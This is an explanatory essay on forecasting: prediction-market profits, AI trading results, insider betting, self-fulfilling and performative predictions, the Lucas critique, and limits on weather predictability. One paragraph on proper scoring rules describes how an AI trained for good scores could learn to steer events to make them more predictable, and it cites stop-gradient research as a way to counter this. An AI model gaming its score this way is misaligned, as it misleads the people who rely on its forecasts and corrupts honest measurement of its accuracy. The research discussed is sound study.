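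Polymarket has plenty of people who lose. Gomez-Cram and colleagues analysed its full history, covering 1.72 million accounts and about $13.8 billion of trading. As *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports, they found that about 3% of accounts did most of the work of moving prices towards the right answer. Everyone else's losses pay for this, according to Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*

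A separate study of Polymarket, summarised by Edelstein (2026) in *Study*, found that 70.8% of users had lost money overall and that the top 1% had taken 84% of the gains. Some of that 1% must have been lucky with a large bet. Gomez-Cram and colleagues tried to separate skill from luck. LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that 44% of the traders they classed as skilled still counted as skilled on data not used to select them. The other 56% had either been lucky or lost their edge.

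### Why some edge always remains

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) concludes that prices can't fully reflect information that is costly to collect. If they did, nobody could profit from collecting it. But if nobody collected it, prices wouldn't reflect it, and anyone who did collect some could make money.

In their model, anyone can pay a cost c to learn something about a share's future value. As more people pay, the price reveals more to those who don't, and the advantage of being informed shrinks. People stop paying when the advantage only just covers the cost. If some people pay and others don't, then

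Var(value | price) / Var(value | information) = e^(2ac)

The left side compares the uncertainty of someone who sees only the price with that of someone who has paid for the information. The term *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. If 2*ac* is 0.1, those who see only the price face about 11% more variance than those who have paid. If AI made the information ten times cheaper, the difference would fall to about 1%.

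Cheap AI forecasts should therefore make market prices more accurate and leave less profit for each person who buys them. The model doesn't limit the profit of a trader whose information nobody else can buy. That trader could earn much more than the information cost them, as Arden did in Kyle's model, until rivals found a way to get it too.

### Thirty years of Medallion

Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund is the best evidence that a forecasting advantage in markets can last. It uses statistical models to predict small, short-lived price movements. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018, and made more than $100 billion in trading profits. Luck can't plausibly explain a record that good over so many trades.

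If Medallion's investors had been able to reinvest all their profits and pay no fees, their money would have compounded at about 63% a year, turning $20 million into about $80 trillion over those 31 years. Medallion's actual profits were less than a seven-hundredth of that, because Renaissance limited the fund's size to keep its trades from moving prices too far. It removed the last outside investors by 2005, kept the fund for its staff, and paid out profits to hold it at around $10 billion. Renaissance's funds for outside investors, which can take much more money, have performed much worse.

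So Medallion's lead lasted, but its gains stopped compounding. A fund that earns 66% on $10 billion makes $6.6 billion in a year, and about the same the next year if it can't grow. Renaissance also protected its methods by publishing nothing about them and binding its staff to strict nondisclosure agreements.

Trading methods lose much of their profit soon after researchers publish them. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tested 97 patterns that academic papers had used to predict share returns, such as a tendency for recent winners to keep winning. Returns from trading on these patterns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop suggests that some patterns were partly flukes. Investors who read the papers and traded on the patterns probably caused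 the rest.

After these patterns in share returns were published, about two-fifths of the original returns remained, mostly on shares that are risky or expensive to trade. Anyone could read about the patterns, but exploiting them still cost money, much as Grossman and Stiglitz would predict.

### AI systems that trade

The founder of the forecasting company Preseen told Alexander of Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. On average, the money doubled about every two weeks. Another seven months at that rate would have brought the total to over $100 billion. But when Alexander asked whether he could do it again, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the limited easy money on Kalshi and people with similar systems were starting to compete for what was left.

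Alexander thinks such profits depend as much on speed and diligence as on accuracy. A skilled person might need several hours to find a mispriced contract and several more to estimate its true value, and could then bet only a few thousand dollars before the mispricing disappeared. An AI system can do this in hundreds of markets a week. This advantage consists mostly of taking many small profits before anyone else does, and it will shrink as other fast systems arrive. The founder of another company, FutureSearch, told Alexander that the company was beating the stock market by 25% with investments chosen so that their returns didn't depend on the market as a whole, though a year or two of such results could be luck.

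Six leading general AI models all lost money trading on Kalshi in early 2026. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each model $10,000 to trade from 12 January to 9 March. The models searched the web, kept notes and made new decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. They lost between 16% and 30.8% of their starting sum. One, a version of xAI's Grok 4.20, was up 15.5% in early February but had lost 20% by the end.

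The cost of trading explains part of the losses. Buyers on prediction markets often pay 2 to 5 cents more for a contract than they could sell it for at the same moment. Someone who buys at 50 cents and can sell only at 48 has lost 4%. The six models made 2,916 trades on Kalshi, so these costs could easily have wiped out a small edge in accuracy. More research wasn't associated with better results, but getting the first bet on a market right was.

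The same six models also had accounts on Polymarket from 9 February and lost only 1.1% there on average. On Kalshi they had to choose from a fixed list of markets, while on Polymarket they could look for any that seemed mispriced. But one model never traded on Polymarket and another made only 18 trades, so some of the improvement came from betting less.

These results are weak evidence about the best systems of December 2026, because the models were general ones without the scaffolds that forecasting companies use, and developers have since replaced them several times. The results do show that a model can forecast fairly well and still lose money. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, point out that trading profits depend on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as accuracy. They propose measuring accuracy by subtracting a system's Brier score from the market's.

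A trader has to wait a long time to find out whether an edge is real. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a system whose Brier score is truly 0.02 better than the market's needs about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of showing it. If the edge is 0.01, it needs about 1,400. An edge of 0.02 is close to the lead that Dominus found for Cassi's system on ForecastBench. Until enough forecasts resolve, a cautious trader should bet less than Kelly's formula recommends, so returns compound more slowly.

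### Betting on secrets

Private information can bring much larger profits than good judgement, at least for a few days. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* alleges that Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier who had helped plan the raid, opened a Polymarket account on about 26 December. He allegedly made some 13 bets, totalling about $33,000, on outcomes such as Maduro losing power by the end of January, and made a profit of about $410,000, which would mean he paid roughly 7.5 cents for each dollar he collected.

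The US futures regulator had never brought insider-trading charges over event contracts until it charged Gannon Van Dyke, a US soldier accused of betting on the Maduro raid, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026). Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on 7 December, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026).

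Other cases followed the same pattern. In the hours before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, six new Polymarket accounts bet that an attack would come by that date, and together made about $1.2 million. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes this trading and notes that Israel has charged a civilian and a military reservist with using classified wartime information to bet. In April, new accounts made hundreds of thousands of dollars from well-timed bets on a ceasefire with Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, on the day the news came out, the White House warned its staff against such trading.

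Company secrets are also worth money. *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026) reports that prosecutors have charged a Google employee who won more than $1 million on Polymarket, partly by betting on the results of Google's own annual ranking of popular searches. In August, Polymarket passed dozens of suspicious cases to prosecutors, according to *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026). In October, Kalshi was examining some small bets that had correctly picked an unlikely candidate for White House press secretary, according to *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (Scripps News, 2026).

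Mitts and Ofir tried to measure how common this is. They examined more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026, looking for bets that were unusually large, well timed, one-sided and profitable. They flagged 210,718 pairs of an account and a market, in which the trader won 69.9% of the time, and estimated the unusual profits at about $143 million. The win rate is high partly because they used profitability to choose the cases. They accept that some cases may be coincidences, but think the total is probably too low, because the method misses small bets and traders who hide their activity.

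For a state, what such bets reveal to its enemies matters more. The price revealed little before the attack on Iran. When one of the six accounts placed its first bet, 71 minutes before the news broke, the price still implied only a 17% chance of an attack by the deadline. In Kyle's model, the dealers know that an informed trader is in the market and adjust the price accordingly. The people who sold these contracts may not have suspected that anyone was informed, or the bets may have been too small to stand out.

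The trades themselves could reveal more than the price does. Polymarket records them on a public ledger, where anyone can see a new account betting heavily that an attack will happen. Brattle's *Should Prediction Markets Allow Trading On Nonpublic Info* (2026) describes a few unusually large bets making prices jump shortly before announcements. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involve contracts on whether something will happen by a certain date, so an intelligence service would know which contracts to watch.

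It would also get many false alarms. Mitts and Ofir's method flags more than two accounts per market on average, even though it can use the final results, which nobody has in advance. Neither Venezuela nor Iran seems to have acted on the bets. Still, the Allies protected Ultra by stopping commanders from attacking some targets. A soldier who bets on a raid risks exposing it for a few hundred thousand dollars, and a government that traded on its own secrets would run the same risk for sums that hardly matter to its budget.

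Some traders have made large profits without inside information. Cornerstone Research's *Regulation of Trading in Prediction Markets* contrasts insiders with a French trader known as "Theo", who made more than $80 million on the 2024 US election after studying the polls and paying for his own. Because his bets all depended on one election, his success is weak evidence that he could do it again. *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*, a post by law professors on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a 21-year-old who stood outside the stadium before the Super Bowl, timed rehearsals of the national anthem, and reportedly made more than $50,000 betting on its length. The post argues that the law should allow this kind of advantage and punish people who misuse information entrusted to them, because markets become accurate only if people can profit from finding things out.

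### Has trading wealth bought power?

The Medallion fund took 31 years to earn $100 billion, which is less than a sixth of what the United States spent on its armed forces in 2018. No private trader has used better forecasts to gain a position of power that others could not take away. Traders have used their fortunes to buy influence, mainly through political donations and charities.

Renaissance shows how such influence can cancel out. In the 2016 US election, Robert Mercer, then the firm's co-chief executive, was among Donald Trump's most important donors, while Simons, the firm's founder, supported Hillary Clinton. Each gave more than $20 million to political causes that year. Mercer's money probably mattered more because he also backed the news site Breitbart and the data company Cambridge Analytica, and two of his family's allies took over Trump's campaign. But other rich donors had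 similar access without being able to predict share prices. Mercer stepped down as co-chief executive in 2017 after criticism of his politics.

A successful trader could instead spend the profits on computers, data and researchers to become a better forecaster. Renaissance did this for decades and its returns stayed high, but it still couldn't make its Medallion fund much bigger. A trader with a larger advantage would still depend on exchanges to accept its orders, banks to hold its money and courts to enforce its contracts, and a government that felt threatened could tax its profits, close the market or seize its accounts.

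The investor George Soros has probably come closest to turning trading profits into political power. His fund made about $1 billion in 1992 by betting that Britain would have to devalue the pound, and he has since given more than $30 billion to his Open Society Foundations, which support liberal causes in many countries. He also founded the Central European University in Budapest. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had once studied at Oxford on a scholarship from Soros, but in 2017 his government passed a law that stopped the university from offering its American degrees in Hungary. The European Union's highest court ruled against the law in 2020, but by then the university had moved most of its teaching to Vienna.

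## Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1992, George Soros's fund bet against the pound by selling pounds, which helped push the pound down. Many other traders were selling too, so the fund may not have decided the outcome, but acting on its forecast made the forecast more likely to come true. This effect is an example of reflexivity.

Soros has built a philosophy around this idea. According to *Soros's reflexivity concept in a complex world* (Davis, 2013), he thinks people try both to understand the world and to change it, and that each activity affects the other. In *Fallibility, reflexivity and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014), he complains that economists have "studiously ignored" this. His criticism is fair for many textbook models, but social scientists had discussed the problem long before he did.

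The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in a way that makes it true (quoted in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, 2009). In his best-known example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is in trouble and rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton was mainly concerned with racial discrimination. American trade unions had shut out Black workers as likely strike-breakers, which left many of those workers with little work except strike-breaking.

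A forecast can also make itself wrong. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that this made economic forecasting impossible. As *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains, he reasoned that a forecast with enough authority to be widely noticed would change what people did, and so turn out wrong.

### Hearing a forecast and acting on it

A forecast can change the outcome because other people hear it. If a traffic service tells drivers that a road is clear, they switch to it and fill it. The outcome can also change because the forecaster acts on the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it thinks the borrower is likely to default. The higher payments make default more likely, even if the borrower never learns what the bank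 predicted.

Secrecy prevents the first effect but not the second. A small trader or a farmer with a few sandbags can act on a private forecast without changing the odds of what it predicts, but a government that fills its granaries or moves an army often can't.

### A forecast that comes true after publication

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a forecaster could allow for the public's reaction and publish a number that would still be right. They showed that Morgenstern had been too pessimistic. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied elections, where a published poll might draw voters towards the leader (bandwagon effect) or the trailing candidate (underdog effect).

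Let f be the published forecast of some share, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and let R(f) be the share that results. The forecast comes true if

R(f) = f

Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. If the forecast is 0, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecast is 1, the result can't be higher. So R(f) − f starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero. If people respond continuously, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the result, R(f) − f must equal zero somewhere in between. At least one forecast therefore comes true once published. (For several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology.)

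Suppose two roads lead to Arden's capital and that, without any forecast, 80% of drivers would take the coast road. When a traffic service publishes a forecast, drivers try to avoid the crowd, and the share taking the coast road is

R(f) = 0.9 − 0.8f

If the service publishes a forecast that 80% of drivers will take the coast road, only 26% take it. If it then publishes a forecast of 26%, about 69% take it. The only forecast that comes true is 50%, because 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

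The service could find this number by trial and error. If it publishes 90% on the first day and the previous day's actual share on each later day, the actual shares will be 18%, 76%, 30%, 66% and so on. Each share is on the opposite side of 50% from the one before, and its distance from 50% is a fifth smaller. If a one-point change in a forecast near 50% moved the actual share by more than one point, the swings around 50% would grow instead.

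Finding the right forecast is harder for an election, because a pollster gets few chances to learn how voters respond. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies disagree about the strength of the bandwagon and underdog effects. A pollster who doesn't know which effect is stronger can't tell whether to adjust a forecast up or down.

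### When no single number is right

The 1954 proof fails if the response to a forecast jumps. Votes and cars come in whole numbers, so every real response has small steps. These hardly matter among thousands of people, but a single decision-maker can cause a much bigger jump.

Suppose the third country is aggressive this autumn. It will close the strait with probability 80% if Arden has no grain stored, but only 20% if Arden's granaries are full, because a closure would then gain it little. As before, storing grain costs 30 million crowns, a shortage costs 100 million, and Arden stores grain when its forecasters put the chance of a closure above 30%. Any forecast above 30% therefore leads Arden to store grain, which lowers the chance to 20%, while any other forecast leads it to store nothing, which makes the chance 80%. No forecast can match the resulting probability, even though Arden keeps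 its forecasts secret.

Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that there may also be no correct public forecast in an otherwise well-behaved market economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025) offers a way round such problems in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. He proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always learn to pass a chosen set of calibration tests, however people respond to the forecasts. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of past forecasts, with their outcomes, that the forecaster has learned from.

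Forecasts can pass these tests without being useful. Arden's forecasters could say slightly under 30% in one such autumn out of six and slightly over 30% in the other five. The strait would then close in 30% of the winters that followed, and anyone who rounded the forecasts to the nearest percentage point would find them perfectly calibrated. But Arden would leave its granaries empty after the lower forecast, when the chance of a closure would be 80%. This would cost Arden about 38 million crowns on average, compared with 30 million if it stored grain every time.

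Arden would do better to ask for two conditional forecasts, one for each thing it might do. Its forecasters could then correctly say that the chance of a closure is 80% if the granaries are empty and 20% if they are full, so Arden would know to fill them.

### Several forecasts that would each come true

When people copy the crowd instead of avoiding it, several forecasts may each come true. Suppose 10% of a Borland bank's depositors need their money this week and will withdraw it whatever the forecast. Another 10% never withdraw. Each of the other 80% withdraws if the published forecast of withdrawals is above a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 30% and 70%.

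| Published forecast of withdrawals | Depositors who withdraw |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% |

The graph of the response is roughly S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% would all come true, but the 50% forecast is fragile. If 52% withdraw after a forecast of 50%, and the forecaster then publishes each week's result as the next forecast, withdrawals rise to 54%, 58%, 66%, 82% and finally 90%.

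Suppose the bank fails if more than 40% of depositors withdraw. A trusted forecaster could predict that 10% or 90% will withdraw, and either forecast would come true once published. The forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between them, but its choice decides whether the bank survives. If Arden's government controlled the forecaster and wanted to hurt Borland, it could have the forecaster publish 90%. Nobody could prove from the forecaster's record that it had done more than correctly predict a bank run.

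Borland can remove this power by guaranteeing depositors' savings. If depositors believe the guarantee, a forecast that others will withdraw gives them no reason to do the same. Only the 10% who need their money will withdraw, so 10% becomes the only forecast that can come true.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of such effects for predictive models, the programs that lenders and websites use to make forecasts about individual people. They call a forecast *performative* if it influences what it predicts. In their notation, θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes once the model is in use, and ℓ for a measure of error such as the squared error behind the Brier score. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

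PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have had a lower error on the data this one produced. Anyone who checks a stable model against that data will therefore find no better model, but a different model would have produced different data and might have had a lower error on it.

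A formula that Perdomo and colleagues use for a biased coin can also put numbers on their loan example. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers are risky firms and half are safe ones. If the bank charged them all the same rate, 70% of the risky firms and 30% of the safe ones would fail. But the bank charges a firm more when it forecasts a higher chance of failure, so each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% raises the firm's chance of failure by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by 0.2 points. The table shows the results for the risky firms. The results for the safe firms mirror these, so the Brier scores are the same.

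| Forecast for risky firms | Share that fail | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The stable forecast is 75%, because issuing it makes the actual probability 75%. A forecast of about 83% isn't calibrated, but it gets the best score. When Arden's forecasters rounded their 80% forecasts up to certainty, their Brier score got worse because the forecasts didn't affect what happened in the strait. The bank's exaggeration makes failure more likely among the firms it calls risky and less likely among those it calls safe, so the outcomes become easier to predict. At least up to 83%, this improves the bank's score more than overstating the odds worsens it.

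When forecasts can change outcomes, good scores are a weaker reason to trust forecasters. The Brier score normally rewards honesty, because forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* points out that a forecaster with influence can also improve its score by making events more predictable, and suggests that this may partly explain human overconfidence. An AI system trained to get good scores could learn to do the same. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study training such a system as if its forecasts had no effect on the outcome. The system then tends towards forecasts that come true and no longer gains from steering events.

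But a forecast that comes true can also be nearly useless. In one of Perdomo's examples, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. To be calibrated, a forecaster has to stay near 50%, which gives a Brier score of about 0.25. Announcing 0% or 100% gives a score of 0.01, because the forecast is wrong only one time in a hundred. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) likewise describes cases in which methods for finding stable models settle on the one with the highest performative risk.

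In practice, developers usually deal with changes in the data by retraining their models. If the bank starts with a forecast of 70% and then uses each year's failure rate as its next forecast, it goes to 74%, then 74.8%, and soon very close to 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, retraining always approaches a stable model in this way. After k rounds, the distance from it is at most

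(εβ/γ)ᵏ × the starting distance

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β measures how much a change in the data alters the direction retraining pushes the model, and γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best settings. Retraining is sure to work if εβ/γ is less than 1. The corresponding factor is 0.2 for the loans and 0.8 for the coast road. In the middle of the bank run it is 2, so each new forecast there lands further from 50%.

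### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that a statistical relation that has predicted well for years may break down once a government uses it to make policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

The standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment in Arden, in per cent, is

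u = 6 − 0.5 × (π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed wages. For decades people have expected 2%. In years when inflation happened to reach 4%, unemployment was 5%, so Arden's forecasters have learned that 4% inflation goes with 5% unemployment. They have predicted unemployment very accurately on that basis.

Arden's government then decides to have 4% inflation every year to keep unemployment at 5%. This works at first, but workers and firms soon come to expect 4% and set wages and prices accordingly, so unemployment returns to 6% and Arden is left with higher inflation. To hold unemployment at 5%, the government would have to keep inflation two points above whatever people expected.

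The forecasters had been accurate, but during a period when nobody was using the relation to make policy. Lucas concluded that economists should model how people form expectations and make decisions, since those are more likely to stay the same when policy changes. His critique doesn't show how fast a relation will break down. A government that uses one sparingly may be able to rely on it for years, but it has less reason to trust past accuracy if it bases its whole strategy on such relations.

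Researchers who study performative prediction accept that using a model will change the data it is meant to predict, and they look for a model that will still work after the change. Partly for this reason, the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that the field does more than repackage Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

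### Measuring the power to steer

How much a forecast changes the outcome depends on how many people follow it. Suppose the traffic service again expects 80% of drivers to take the coast road and publishes that figure. The forecast will be wrong by about half a percentage point if 1% of drivers use the service, and by 54 points if they all do. Morgenstern had already seen that a single dominant forecast would have more effect than several competing ones.

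Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this observation into a measure. A firm's *performative power* is the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by changing what its system does:

P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here u is a person, z(u) is what that person does now, z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm took action f, and dist measures how different the two are. If every driver uses the traffic service and it is now publishing a forecast of 50%, it can move the share of drivers on the coast road to anything between 10% and 90%, so its power measured by that share is 0.4.

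Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's performative power, P, limits what it can gain by steering people. A firm that fits its model to existing data has a performative risk (its expected error after people respond to the model) at most 4LP higher than the optimal model's, where L is the most that the error can change when the data change by one unit. If P is zero, the firm gains nothing from trying to influence people and can only try to predict them better.

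Search engines order their results using predictions of what the user wants, and that order affects what the user clicks. To measure this effect, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, recruited more than 80 people to install a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results at random. Over five months and about 57,000 searches, moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the extension also added adverts or shopping boxes, clicks fell by 66%.

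The experiment bears on a European Commission case in which Google was fined €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the results in a thought experiment about a rival service that gets 80% of its search referrals from Google, 70% of them while it is among the top two results. They reduce the 66% effect by a fifth to allow for the smaller effect in second place:

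0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

So Google could influence about 30% of the rival's traffic. The experiment is good evidence that people follow a ranking they trust, because it randomized the order each person saw. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of wars or bank runs, where people have more at stake and more reason to check the forecast.

Competition can sharply reduce performative power. In one of Hardt and colleagues' models, it falls to zero when two firms offer equally good services, because people always go to the firm that treats them better. Cheap AI forecasts should therefore make it harder for any one forecaster to steer the public. But firms acting together would have as much power as a monopoly, according to the same paper. If many AI forecasters relied on the same few general models and made the same mistakes, they might unintentionally steer many people in the same direction.

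### How long people keep believing

A forecaster can steer people only while they trust it, and the coast road service would lose drivers' trust by steering them. If the service wanted 74% of drivers to take that road, perhaps because its owner had a petrol station there, it would have to publish a forecast of 20%. Drivers would soon notice that the forecast was wrong by 54 points every day. Once they stopped listening, 80% would take the coast road again, whatever the service published.

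The bank run is more dangerous because the forecaster can steer depositors and still be right. But the forecaster needs a large following to do this. Suppose only some of the 80% of depositors who might panic believe the alarming forecast, while the rest trust a rival forecaster who predicts 10%. Unless at least three-quarters of that group believe the alarming forecast, withdrawals will fall short of any alarming figure the forecaster publishes.

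A false forecast could still do harm. If Arden forecast that 90% of a Borland bank's depositors would withdraw their money, and half of the depositors believed it, that half would withdraw and the bank would fail. But the forecast would be wrong by 40 percentage points, so depositors at the next bank would have good reason to ignore a similar one. Arden could bring down one Borland bank this way, and perhaps a second, but it would lose the reputation that had made its forecasts powerful.

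## How far ahead the future can be predicted

Nobody can say what the weather will be on a particular day next year, even though storms don't respond to forecasts. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow, and beyond a point called the predictability horizon, a forecast is no better than the average for the time of year.

### How errors grow

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow roughly exponentially. The rate of growth, λ, is called the Lyapunov exponent. If a forecaster's measurements are wrong by δ₀ at the start, and the forecast remains useful until its error reaches Δ, then its horizon, as Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani explain in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, is about

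T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Suppose Arden and Borland both want to know where a storm will be, and a forecast is useful if it is within 320 km of the storm's actual position. Errors double every two days, so λ is ln(2)/2, or about 0.35 a day. Borland can locate the storm to within 10 km today. Its error doubles five times before it reaches 320 km, so its horizon is 10 days.

| Error in today's measurement | Horizon |
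|---|---|
| 10 km | 10 days |
| 1 km | 16.6 days |
| 100 m | 23.3 days |
| 10 m | 29.9 days |

If Arden's satellites are ten times as accurate as Borland's, Arden can forecast only 6.6 days further ahead. Even with measurements a thousand times as accurate, Arden could forecast only three times as far ahead as Borland. If errors doubled every four days instead of two, every horizon in the table would double.

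*Predictability*, a review of the subject, says this formula is too simple for realistic systems. λ is an average, and errors grow faster from some starting states than from others. λ also describes the growth of very small errors only, and larger ones may grow at a different rate.

Forecasters can make use of this variation. Palmer (2024) describes in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* how weather services run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The closer together the forecasts stay, the more predictable the weather is. Some relief agencies now choose a threshold probability for extreme weather in advance and send supplies as soon as the forecast probability passes it, much as Arden decides when to store grain.

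### Lorenz's finite horizon

The formula allows forecasts as far ahead as anyone likes, provided the first measurement is good enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that better measurements cannot extend forecasts of the atmosphere indefinitely. Errors in the position of a large storm double about every three days, but errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. These small errors eventually spread to the whole storm. In Lorenz's simple model, the limit was about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest weather patterns.

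Palmer illustrates the argument with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and can predict storms seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model include smaller movements of air. But if errors at that smaller scale grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. However often the meteorologists halve the boxes, the horizon never exceeds

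7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

This would be much worse for Arden than the first formula, under which every tenfold improvement in its measurements adds the same 6.6 days. If Borland could already forecast 13 days ahead, Arden could not get more than a day in front, however much it spent.

Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether such a limit follows from the equations of fluid motion. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the general theory guarantees that predictability will decay but doesn't give the rate. The familiar figure of two weeks goes back to a 1966 report, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, which found that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days.

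More recent simulations suggest that cutting starting errors to a tenth of their present size would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes from about 10 days to about 15. In the simple formula, that corresponds to errors doubling every day and a half. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and concluded that, in practice, errors in the large-scale pattern may often limit forecasts more than errors at the smallest scales.

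### What AI has done for weather forecasts

Weather services used to rely mainly on supercomputers that solve the equations governing the atmosphere. AI weather models instead learn from about 40 years of records to predict how the weather will change over the next 6 to 24 hours, and they repeat that step to forecast further ahead.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company's model predicted cyclones from 2023 and 2024 as accurately three days ahead as earlier models did two days ahead. At the previous rate of progress, that gain would have taken about ten years.

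The model has also done well on live storms. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September, its five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, and its forecasts of their strength were about as accurate. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October, conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. The model predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the center's own blend of models.

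The center's forecasters make larger errors than the AI models, even though they can see the AI forecasts before issuing their own, partly because they deliberately give up some accuracy for consistency. AI forecasts of Hurricane Lowell's path near Hawaii jumped around between runs, and officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that changes every six hours. In Murphy's terms, the center accepts lower quality for higher value. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) explains that the forecasters also check the models against live aircraft and satellite data.

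A day's extra warning helps anyone in a storm's path, but it gives no state a lead over the others, because Google DeepMind has released the cyclone model for anyone to use. The model can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute on a single Google AI chip.

### Does the two-week limit hold?

One study has produced good "forecasts" far beyond two weeks, but only with hindsight. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) ran GraphCast, an AI weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors and cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of more precise runs, forecasts of the large-scale pressure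 pattern stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33.

Vonich and Hakim tried the same adjusted starting states in another AI model, Pangu-Weather. The adjustments reduced the error four days ahead by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. If they had only corrected mistakes in the measurements, they should have helped any good model by a similar amount. Much of the gain in GraphCast therefore probably came from starting states that happened to cancel GraphCast's faults. Vonich and Hakim agree that model faults played a part, and they have no way to find such starting states before the weather happens. But they think the results are easiest to explain if the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable for at least 30 days.

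Another reason for caution is that AI models don't reproduce the fast error growth behind Lorenz's limit. When researchers make tiny changes to the starting state, the forecasts diverge much more slowly than in physics-based models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found this problem in four recent AI models that give probabilities instead of single forecasts.

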